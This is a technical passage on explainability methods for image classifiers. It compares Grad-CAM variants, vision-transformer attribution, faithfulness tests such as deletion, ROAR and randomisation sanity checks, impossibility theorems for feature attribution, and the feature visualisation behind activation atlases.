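$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right) A^k_{ij}\right)$$

*LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is designed to work on several layers of a network, so that it can combine the coarse heatmap from the last layer with finer ones from earlier layers. A single weight per channel is especially unsuitable for early layers. For example, a detector for vertical edges responds all over a photograph, and one number can't separate the edges of a cat from those of a sofa.

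In the 2 × 2 example, LayerCAM gives 12 and 0, the same as HiResCAM. The two methods differ when channels make contributions of opposite sign at the same location. Suppose a second feature map has the value 5 at the top left, with a derivative of −3. That location contributes 12 − 15 = −3, and HiResCAM leaves it blank. LayerCAM drops the −15 and shows 12, so it marks a place that on balance lowered the score.

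This matters a great deal for explanation, though it may not matter to someone who wants to outline objects, which was the purpose of LayerCAM. Cai lists LayerCAM among the methods that confuse localisation with explanation, and illustrates this with a heatmap for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, on a photograph of a cat and a dog. The network considered that class the least likely, and a good explanation for it should not highlight the animals.

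### Grad-CAM++ and its positive gradients

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different problem, which is that averaging the gradients gives small objects too little weight. Suppose three feature maps, each with 80 locations, detect three objects of the same class. The maps are active at 15, 4 and 2 locations, and the derivative is 1 where they are active and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM then weights the maps by 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest object nearly vanishes from the heatmap even though its detector is just as relevant as the others.

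Their solution is to replace the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive derivatives. Up to a constant that disappears in rescaling, the weight of channel $k$ is

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right), \qquad a^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq}}$$

with $a^k_{ij}$ set to zero where the derivative is zero. It still takes only one backward pass.

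The result is still one weight per channel, though. In the 2 × 2 example, $a$ is 1/(2 + 3 × 8) = 1/26 at the top left, the weight is 3/26, and both corners get about 0.46. After rescaling, the heatmap is identical to Grad-CAM's.

In real networks, the elaborate coefficients have very little effect. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed them for 10,000 photographs on VGG-16. They were nearly always close to 1/2, because the second term in the denominator was usually tiny compared with 2, unlike in the example. If all the coefficients are 1/2, the method reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative derivatives removed before averaging. This simpler version and Grad-CAM++ produced nearly identical heatmaps.

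Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants when differentiating even though they depend on the activations. They compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides to get $\alpha = 2x$, when the answer is $\alpha = x$. They also found rare coefficients below −1,000,000, which occur when the denominator is close to zero. I think these are mostly harmless. If the activations come from a ReLU, they cannot be negative, so the denominator can approach zero only where the derivative is negative, and the formula discards those locations.

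Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported better results for Grad-CAM++ than for Grad-CAM. They multiplied each ImageNet picture by its heatmap, so that only the highlighted parts stayed visible, and the network's confidence fell by 36.84% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 46.56% with Grad-CAM. But broad heatmaps hide less of the picture, so this measure favours them whether or not they are faithful. Thirteen people without expertise also compared the heatmaps for 250 pictures. Grad-CAM++ received 110 points and Grad-CAM 56, with 84 for "same". But people can prefer the less accurate heatmap, as the HiResCAM ratings show.

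Lerma and Lucas warn that some programs labeled "Grad-CAM" remove the negative derivatives before averaging, and that some start from the probability instead of the logit. Two papers that both report Grad-CAM heatmaps may therefore have computed different things.

### Measuring score changes instead

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM get their weights without any gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, use each feature map as a mask. The program enlarges the map to the size of the picture, rescales it, multiplies the picture by it and runs the network on the result. If $H_k$ is the enlarged map and $I_b$ a blank picture, the weight in one common description is

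$$\alpha^c_k = S_c(I \odot H_k) - S_c(I_b)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Ablation-CAM does the reverse. It sets one feature map to zero inside the network and bases the weight on how far the logit falls.

Both methods avoid saturated and noisy gradients, but they need one run per channel, or 512 runs for a layer with 512 channels. Cai puts the cost at typically hundreds of times that of the gradient methods. (Ablation-CAM can at least reuse the layers before the one it alters.)

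Score-CAM may partly measure the network's reaction to the mask, because a picture dimmed by a feature map looks like nothing in the training data. In the version Cai describes, a softmax turns the scores of the masked pictures into weights, so all the weights are positive and even a feature that counts against the class brightens the heatmap a little. Ablation-CAM has the same weakness as occlusion maps, because it gives two channels a weight of zero when either one is enough on its own.

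Neither method solves the problem in the 2 × 2 example. Both still multiply a whole feature map by one number, so the two corners have equal values whatever that number is.

| Method | Top left | Bottom right | Runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 12 | −4 | |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 2 | one forward, one backward |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.46 | 0.46 | one forward, one backward |
| Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM | equal | equal | about one forward per channel |
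| LayerCAM | 12 | 0 | one forward, one backward |
| HiResCAM | 12 | 0 (−4 before ReLU) | one forward, one backward |

A method without gradients can still get this right if it alters locations instead of channels. Removing the top left activation lowers the logit by 12, and removing the bottom right one raises it by 4. ReciproCAM, which Eshghi and colleagues review, alters the feature maps by location. Its developers report that it runs 148 times faster than Score-CAM.

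### Explaining a difference between two classes

Even a perfect heatmap for one class can fail to show why the network chose that class over a similar one. The blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds, and they differ mainly in the colour of their wings. On a photograph of a grosbeak, the Grad-CAM heatmaps for the two classes are nearly identical, and both cover the blue body. Both heatmaps are correct, since the body raises both logits, but they don't show why the network chose the grosbeak.

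Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, therefore explain a difference between logits. They replace $S_c$ with $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Derivatives of a difference are differences of derivatives, so the channel weights become

$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \alpha^c_k - \gamma\,\alpha^d_k$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary Grad-CAM. Zhang, Gu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and average over the three most similar classes. The subtraction has to come before ReLU, because ReLU removes the negative values from each heatmap, and subtracting one finished heatmap from another gives a noisy result. The same change of target works with LayerCAM and Score-CAM, and it adds little computation for the gradient methods.

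The Finer-CAM paper tested this by covering the most highlighted 5% of the pixels and measuring how much more the confidence fell for the right class than for its closest rival. On a collection of 525 bird species, this difference rose from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with Finer-CAM. A standard deletion test, which measures only the right class, showed almost no difference between the methods (0.079 and 0.076). Some improvement on the new measure was to be expected, because it measures the same contrast between classes that Finer-CAM computes.

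The choice of comparison class matters more than the average shows. The figure was 0.198 when the comparison was with the network's second guess, but 0.174 with its fourth guess, the same as with no comparison. The choice also changes which parts of the image the heatmap marks. For one yellow bird, Grad-CAM marked the neck and chest, while comparisons with three similar species marked the wing, the head and the back. These heatmaps don't contradict each other, because each explains a different choice. A Finer-CAM heatmap therefore means little unless its caption names the comparison class. The comparison also doesn't recover what averaging the gradients loses, unless the user combines it with a method that works location by location.

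### What changes for vision transformers

In a vision transformer, the grid of patch tokens can replace the feature maps. The program treats each component of the token vectors as a channel and applies the Grad-CAM formula unchanged.

The usual advice to pick the last layer fails for a vision transformer whose logits depend only on the extra classification token. After the last self-attention step, the patch tokens no longer affect the logits, so the gradients with respect to those tokens are zero, and so is the heatmap. The user has to choose a point before that step. Even then, attention mixes information from different locations, so a bright square at the top left of the heatmap doesn't prove that the evidence was at the top left of the image.

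The attention weights, which the model computes anyway, are a poor guide to its decision. They determine how much information each token takes from every other token, but don't show how that information affects the class logits. Suppose the classification token gives one patch a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1. If information from the first patch has no effect on the "tiger cat" logit, while information from the second would add 5 at a weight of 1, the patches contribute 0 and 0.5, the reverse of their ranking by attention. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights across all the layers, has the same defect. Eshghi and colleagues also criticise it for assuming that information flows linearly through the model.

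Relevance propagation is meant to trace the contributions themselves. It passes the output score back one layer at a time, dividing each amount among the inputs that produced it. According to *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the relevance of all the pixels should add up to the score, and no pixel should have negative relevance. The second condition means that the heatmap can't show evidence against a class. Relevance-CAM weights the channels of convolutional networks by relevance, which is more reliable than gradients in the earlier layers.

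Chefer, Gur and Wolf adapted relevance propagation to transformers in 2021. Eshghi and colleagues explain that the extra paths make this difficult. Each layer adds its output to a copy of its input, which travels along a skip connection. If the copy supplies 6 of 10 units and the attention step supplies 4, the relevance has to split 6 to 4. The method tracks both paths through every layer and produces one number per patch for the chosen class. It did better than methods based on attention alone, but someone has to write rules for each component of the model, whereas Grad-CAM needs only the ordinary backward pass. Chefer, Gur and Wolf later extended the method to models in which text tokens attend to image tokens.

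Another group of methods changes the transformer so that its attention is easier to interpret. MCTformer has a separate classification token for each class, so the attention from the "dog" token to the patches is a heatmap for dogs. Prompt-CAM keeps the trained transformer's weights and adds a learned input vector for each class, whose attention shows distinguishing traits such as a bird's markings. As with CAM, the heatmap explains the altered model, not the original.

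### Models that combine pictures and text

CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a picture matches a text, has no fixed list of classes. The text's score replaces the logit, so a user can request a heatmap for any phrase, and the result depends on the wording. When Zhang, Gu and colleagues asked for "red epaulets" on a photograph of a bird with red shoulder patches, Grad-CAM produced only a weak response. When they compared "red epaulets" with "bird", following Finer-CAM's approach, the heatmap marked the patches accurately. Score-CAM is very slow on CLIP. A variant called gScoreCAM is about eight times faster because it uses gradients to select the most promising channels and runs the masks only for those.

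When a model writes a whole answer about a picture, we have to choose which output to explain. Most of these models produce one word at a time, so methods such as LLaVA-CAM and Token Activation Maps can trace each word back to the picture. A newer kind of model starts with a blank answer and fills in all the words in parallel over several rounds. *Diffusion-CAM* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts Grad-CAM to these newer models. It adds up the final scores of the chosen words and computes the derivatives of that sum with respect to the image tokens. The derivatives must come from a round where the model still holds all the image tokens, which in one model is only the earliest round.

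Diffusion-CAM then averages the derivatives over the grid, as Grad-CAM does, so the problem in the 2 × 2 example returns. Four clean-up steps follow, including one that dims any region whose value is below a threshold and another that subtracts patterns associated with repeated words such as "the". The resulting heatmaps look much cleaner and fit the objects better. But the dimming step uses only the heatmap's statistics, with no further information from the model, so if the model did rely a little on the background, this step would hide it. The title calls the explanations faithful, but the reported gains are in localisation and visual quality, which are different from faithfulness.

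### Why there is no ranking

Eshghi and colleagues find that the field is moving towards comparisons between classes, combinations of several layers, and heatmaps for tokens. They decline to rank the 57 methods they cover because the papers use different layers, image sizes, thresholds and ways of covering pixels. Many papers also report measures that can't be compared with each other, such as segmentation quality and the effect of deleting pixels. When several methods did go through the same test, newer ones were not always better. They recommend Grad-CAM and similar methods for a first look, because they are fast and convenient.

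Small details can matter as much as the choice of method. ScoreCAM++ differs from Score-CAM mainly in how it rescales the feature maps, yet its developers report that the highlighted region preserves the network's confidence much better. Other methods sharpen the heatmap with a second model, such as one that outlines objects, but the neat outline may then come from that model and reveal nothing about the classifier. Eshghi and colleagues want papers to report the layer, target, rescaling, threshold, number of passes and any outside model.

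Surprisingly, the 57 in their review do not include HiResCAM, which comes with a proof of what its heatmap means for a stated class of networks. They searched only selected publishers and conferences.

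## Tests of whether a heatmap is faithful to the model

The proof that HiResCAM's heatmaps are faithful covers only networks that end in a single fully connected layer. For other networks, and for most other methods, researchers need experiments to test whether a heatmap reflects what the model used. These experiments are hard to design well.

Checking that a heatmap falls on the object doesn't establish that it is faithful to the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps for an ImageNet network with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that traces the outlines in a photograph without a classifier or training data. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. In a photograph of one bird against the sky, most of the edges belong to the bird, so the edge detector marks the bird even though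 its output contains no information about any model.

As with the ducks and the water, a faithful heatmap can also fall on the background and fail a comparison with a hand-drawn outline.

### Removing the marked pixels

If a heatmap correctly shows which pixels matter, removing them should change the class's score. The deletion test removes pixels in order, starting with the brightest on the heatmap, and plots the score after each step. With a good heatmap, the score falls quickly. The insertion test starts from a blurred or blank picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. The area under each curve summarises the result, and should be small for deletion and large for insertion. Sarpong and Commey, who credit both curves to Petsiuk and colleagues, note that neither needs human annotation.

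In heatmaps like Grad-CAM's, much of the pixel order comes from interpolation. The last feature maps of a ResNet measure 7 × 7, and Jalwana and colleagues point out that when the heatmap is enlarged to 224 × 224, interpolation produces 99.9% of its values. Within each square of 32 × 32 pixels, the order of deletion reflects blending between neighbouring values rather than anything the network computed.

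A more serious flaw is that deletion creates pictures unlike any in the training data. If someone cuts a grey hole in a photograph and the score falls, the missing pixels may have mattered, or the network may respond badly to grey holes. The result also depends on what fills the hole. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, filled the holes with patches from a blurred copy of the same picture, which keeps the colours and removes the texture. They still regard the altered pictures as partly implausible and the test as imperfect.

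ROAR (Remove and Retrain), by Hooker and colleagues, trains a new network on pictures with pixels deleted, so that the holes are familiar to it. The experimenter deletes the pixels that the heatmap marks as brightest, say the top 30%, from every picture, then trains a network from scratch on the result and measures its accuracy. A second network is trained on pictures with 30% of their pixels deleted at random. If the heatmaps are good, the first network should be much less accurate than the second. A companion test, KAR (Keep and Retrain), keeps only the brightest pixels and checks whether a network can still learn from them.

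Each point on the curve requires a full training run, so ROAR has been limited to small experiments. ROAR also tests a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose the original classifier recognised tiger cats only by their stripes, and the heatmaps correctly marked the stripes. With the stripes removed, the new network can learn to use the ears, and its accuracy may hardly fall, which gives the faithful heatmaps a poor score.

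The new network can also learn the label from the outline of the hole, since a bird-shaped heatmap leaves a bird-shaped hole. ROAD (Remove and Debias) tries to correct for this without retraining. It fills each deleted pixel with a slightly noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the outline hard to detect. Eshghi and colleagues list it among the measures in current use. The filled region is still a guess at what the image would look like without the evidence, and a different guess could give a different score.

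These tests use only the order of the pixels. A measure called infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey attribute to Yeh and colleagues, also checks the sizes of the attributions. Write $\phi$ for the attributions, $f(x)$ for the score and $I$ for the amount that the experimenter subtracts from each input. Then

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top \phi - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

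The first term is the drop in score that the attributions predict, and the second is the actual drop. The measure averages the squared difference between them over many choices of $I$.

That choice can make a large difference. In the earlier example, where the output stops rising once two inputs add up to 1, the Shapley values are 1/2 each when both inputs are 1, but both derivatives are zero.

| What the experimenter removes | Actual fall | Squared error of (1/2, 1/2) | Squared error of (0, 0) |
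|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both inputs | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the experimenter removes only one input at a time, the derivatives get a perfect score, even though they give no credit to either of the two inputs. The Shapley values score better once more than a fifth of the trials remove both. Neither answer is wrong, because whether an explanation counts as faithful depends on which changes it should predict. A paper that reports a faithfulness score without describing those changes leaves out information readers need to interpret it.

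### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues changed the network instead of the picture. Replacing its weights with random numbers erases everything it learned, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot have depended on that learning. They randomised the layers one after another from output to input, computing a new heatmap after each step. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the others as trained.

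In a related test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The experiments used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

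| Method | What happened when the weights became random | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | The map changed | pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed | pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | fail |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | The map looked similar, but its signs were scrambled | mixed |

The results were mixed because both methods multiply by the pixel values, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still looks like the picture. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar when they ignored the signs of the heatmap values, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who looks only at the pictures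 could easily mistake a heatmap of a randomised network for a real explanation.

The fine details in Guided Grad-CAM's pictures come from Guided Backpropagation, so this failure is another reason not to treat those details as evidence of what the network learned.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests. Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps with SSIM, a measure of how similar two pictures are in brightness, contrast and structure. By that measure, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Sarpong and Commey rate the evidence for the Grad-CAM family as only partial.

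Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A trained network uses the digit, and a random network can hardly respond to anything else, so the correct heatmaps for the two may be nearly the same. Similar heatmaps would then not be evidence of a faulty method. ImageNet has a milder form of the same problem, because many of its pictures show one centred object.

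They therefore built tasks in which the correct heatmaps for two networks should differ. In one, they paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one picture in each pair determined the label. They trained a ResNet on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained ResNet, but both pictures for an untrained one. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images of digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation marked the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

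Guided Backpropagation therefore does depend on the model, at least sometimes. The evidence is a set of example heatmaps without measurements, and it doesn't show that the method is faithful for an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation.

Binder and colleagues found a conflict between tests. In their deletion test with blurred patches, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat gradient maps, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Yet both methods do poorly when the weights are random. (Several members of the group helped develop relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome.) The group offers two explanations for the conflict.

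One problem with the randomisation test is that a method that drew pure noise would get an excellent score, because unrelated random patterns provably come close to the lowest possible SSIM. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of why gradient maps do well on the test.

The other is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the model's processing intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful heatmap leaves it dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay important. If one of two equally large groups of activations is at least ten times as strong as the other, the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more to the next neuron is at most about 3%, by the paper's formula. In a ResNet, the skip connections carry information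 around the randomised layer, and the logits before and after randomisation were significantly correlated, so the explanation should also stay partly the same.

This second argument isn't a full defence of Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly changed even when every layer of Inception v3 was random. But both arguments make the test less useful for ranking methods. Binder and colleagues recommend using it only to check whether randomisation has any effect on the heatmap, not to choose between two methods that pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomisation affected every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified, but that its effect on the infidelity score depended on how the random weights were drawn.

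Researchers still read too much into passing this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of vision transformer and found little similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomization. The paper took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but heatmaps of random noise would also have passed.

### Hiding part of the picture from the network

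A test with a known answer avoids most of these disputes. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that cannot use the bottom of the image, so any brightness in that part of the heatmap is an error.

They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, leaving final feature maps of 14 × 14, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the lower nine rows of those maps to the first fully connected layer. The top five rows still depend on large patches of the picture, some of which reach far down, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, have no influence at all. After training, the network's top prediction was correct for 66.5% of ImageNet's validation pictures, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction, so it was a realistic classifier.

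Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 pictures by pasting the bottom of one photograph under the top of another of the same kind of animal. They used an image generator to make 100 more, each showing one animal stacked on top of another. In both sets, the blind strip contains something that looks like evidence for the class. The score compares the heatmap's strength in the strip with its strength in the whole picture, each measured as the square root of the sum of squared values. A heatmap with the same brightness everywhere would score about 49.

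| Method | Pasted pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Eigen-CAM, which shows the dominant pattern in the feature maps and ignores the class, did slightly worse than a uniform heatmap. Grad-CAM did better, but it still marked animals that could not have affected the prediction. As before, this happens because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. HiResCAM instead multiplies the rows the model ignores by their derivatives, which are exactly zero.

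HiResCAM gets a perfect score but makes the opposite error, leaving out pixels that the network can use. Its heatmap is blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only the bottom 24% has no influence. The 37% in between can affect the output through activations in the top five rows of the feature maps. HiResCAM assigns credit for those activations to their positions on the grid, so the enlarged heatmap shows it too high up.

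Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a small network with random weights and more than 20 filters. On average over the random weights, Grad-CAM gives a positive value wherever the picture is not black, including in the half that the network cannot use. The average has to be positive because, with random weights, the total at each location is as likely to be negative as positive, and ReLU keeps only the positive totals. The experiment with the trained network is therefore much stronger evidence, although it doesn't apply to standard ResNets, where Grad-CAM on the last layer is exact.

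Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test. Both findings can be true, because a heatmap can depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong part of the image.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that attributions can be useless for some purposes even when the method works exactly as designed. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score over a set of baseline inputs $\mu$:

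$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values, have both properties.

Attributions from a complete method don't show how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising one value slightly would raise or lower the score. Suppose two models each take a single input $x$, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model outputs $x$. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the input an attribution of 1 in both. But raising the input slightly raises the first model's output and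 lowers the second's.

The theorem extends this to many inputs under two assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood of the input, as a black image normally does. The family of possible models must also contain functions that behave in any given way near the input and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks satisfy this easily, but purely linear models do not.

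Take any two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as rising and falling, and any rule for guessing between them from the attribution. Write Spec for the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the score rises, and Sens for its worst-case chance when the score falls. Then

$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$$

A coin flip already reaches this limit, with a chance of 1/2 in both cases, so no rule that uses only the attributions is guaranteed to do better.

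The theorem describes the worst case, and the networks people train in practice could be easier to read. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on MNIST, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used several methods to predict how the score would respond to changes in single pixels, and all of them, including plain gradients, performed close to random guessing. But people usually use a heatmap to ask about a region, such as a watermark, rather than a single pixel. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but the experiment on pictures did not test groups.

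Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, but the theorem shows that this does not make it informative about the model's behaviour near the input. Sarpong and Commey misstate the result when they summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM, which is not complete because its values need not add up to the logit. Sarpong and Commey classify Grad-CAM as linear, though ReLU breaks linearity. The theorem also does not contradict HiResCAM's guarantee, because the networks that guarantee covers are linear from the last feature maps onwards.

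The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM's averaging causes a similar problem. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, the derivatives were 3 at the top left, −1 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. A network whose derivatives are 0.5 at all four locations has the same average, so it produces the same Grad-CAM heatmap for the same feature map. The heatmap therefore can't show whether increasing the value at the bottom right would lower the score, as in the first network, or raise it, as in the second.

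Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about the model and then running the model many times to answer it. Their example is whether the model depends on a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray. If the score cannot change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs would detect such a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This is slow compared with one backward pass, but feasible for a single important question.

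Other impossibility results concern inputs that carry the same information. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when a group of features is correlated, attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions, but attributions to whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a proof checked by computer in Lean, that under such correlation no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, if stripes and pointed ears always occur together, two training runs may produce equally good networks, one relying on the stripes and the other on the ears. A ranking that is faithful to each network has to differ between them, so it isn't stable.

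### When methods and tests disagree

According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because methods with different baselines measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement reveals something about the model only when the methods share a baseline and other assumptions.

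Agreement between methods can also mislead. On the network with the blind strip, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all scored around 20. Comparing the three would not have revealed the error, because they share the step that causes it.

The tests also conflict with each other. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between several measures of faithfulness, and that the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. Sarpong and Commey sensibly recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree, but this gives no way to decide which measure is right.

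These difficulties matter in everyday uses of Grad-CAM. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from phone photographs taken in Bangladesh, and it reached 99.52% accuracy on 12 classes. They concluded from Grad-CAM heatmaps that its predictions rest on the diseased parts of the leaf and not on the background. They had good reason to check, because the network could have used the soil or lighting as a shortcut.

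Mandal and colleagues criticise earlier work on plant disease for showing selected heatmaps without measuring how well they agree with experts' annotations. Measuring that agreement would be an improvement, but it would test how accurately the heatmaps locate the disease, and an edge detector might also do quite well at that on a leaf covered in spots. Establishing that the background doesn't matter requires changing the soil behind the leaf and checking whether the predictions stay the same.

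## How an activation atlas is built

An activation atlas is meant to show which features the network has learned. Even a faithful heatmap of a diseased leaf can't show them. The atlas's synthetic pictures come from feature visualisation, an older technique that has its own problems.

### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation searches for an image that strongly excites a chosen part of a network, such as one channel or one class logit. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise. Backpropagation gives the derivative of the channel's activation with respect to every pixel, as it does for a logit in a gradient map. The program changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats this on the new image, 2,560 times for most pictures in the article. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

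An image that starts as noise should contain only what raises the channel's activation. Searching a collection for the photographs that activate the channel most would be simpler, but if they all show dogs on grass, we can't tell from them whether the channel responds to the dogs or the grass.

Fine, meaningless patterns can also raise the activation, and without further constraints they dominate the image. These patterns never occur in photographs and seem to be closely related to adversarial inputs. They appear to arise partly because the steps that shrink the grid inside the network leave checkerboard patterns in the gradients.

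Regularisation means adding constraints that steer the search towards more natural images. One method penalises fine detail, for example by blurring the image slightly at every step, but this also discourages real edges. Another randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert rotate the image by up to 5 degrees and rescale it by up to 5%. A third method searches only among images that a separate model, trained on photographs, can generate. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but makes it hard to tell what came from the classifier and what came from the other model.

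The article also recommends adjusting the strengths of coarse and fine patterns instead of individual pixels, and scaling down the fine ones. The pictures looked much better, but the experiments didn't establish whether this only speeds up the search or also changes which image it reaches.

A single picture can still mislead. One channel's picture showed eyes and downward curves, suggesting that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the program had to produce several different pictures, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. Another channel responded to cats, foxes and cars. Because of mixtures like this, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert doubt that single channels are the right units for understanding a network.

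### Feature inversion

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, compares channels to the letters of the alphabet. We learn much less about English from the letters alone than from how they combine into words. There are far too many combinations of 512 channels to draw, so feature inversion draws only combinations that real images have produced. The program runs an image through the network, records the activation vector at one location, and synthesises a picture that produces a similar vector.

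Write $v$ for the recorded vector and $h$ for the vector that the synthetic picture produces. The usual objective is the dot product $h \cdot v$, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The search can make this large by exciting one channel enormously and neglecting the others. Carter and colleagues therefore multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

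$$(h\cdot v)\left(\frac{h\cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}\right)^{n} = \frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}}$$

Suppose there are two channels and the target is (1, 1).

| Vector from the picture | Dot product | Cosine | Score with n = 2 | Score with n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0.71 | 5 | 2.5 |

The dot product alone ranks (10, 0) first, even though the second channel is inactive. The cosine reverses the order, but it wouldn't work well alone either, because (0.01, 0.01) would score as high as (4, 4), and a picture that barely activates the network would count as a perfect match.

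*Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook that reproduces the method, sets $n$ to 4 and replaces any cosine below 0.1 with 0.1. This probably keeps the search from stalling at the start, when noise may give a cosine near zero. The notebook also "whitens" the target, which reduces the weight of directions that are strong in most activation vectors. Suppose two uncorrelated channels have average squared activations of 100 and 1. Whitening divides the target's entries by those numbers, so (10, 2) becomes (0.1, 2), and the picture will mostly show what the second channel detects. Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the pictures but don't fully understand why. With whitening, a picture emphasises what is unusual about a vector and may leave out much of the rest.

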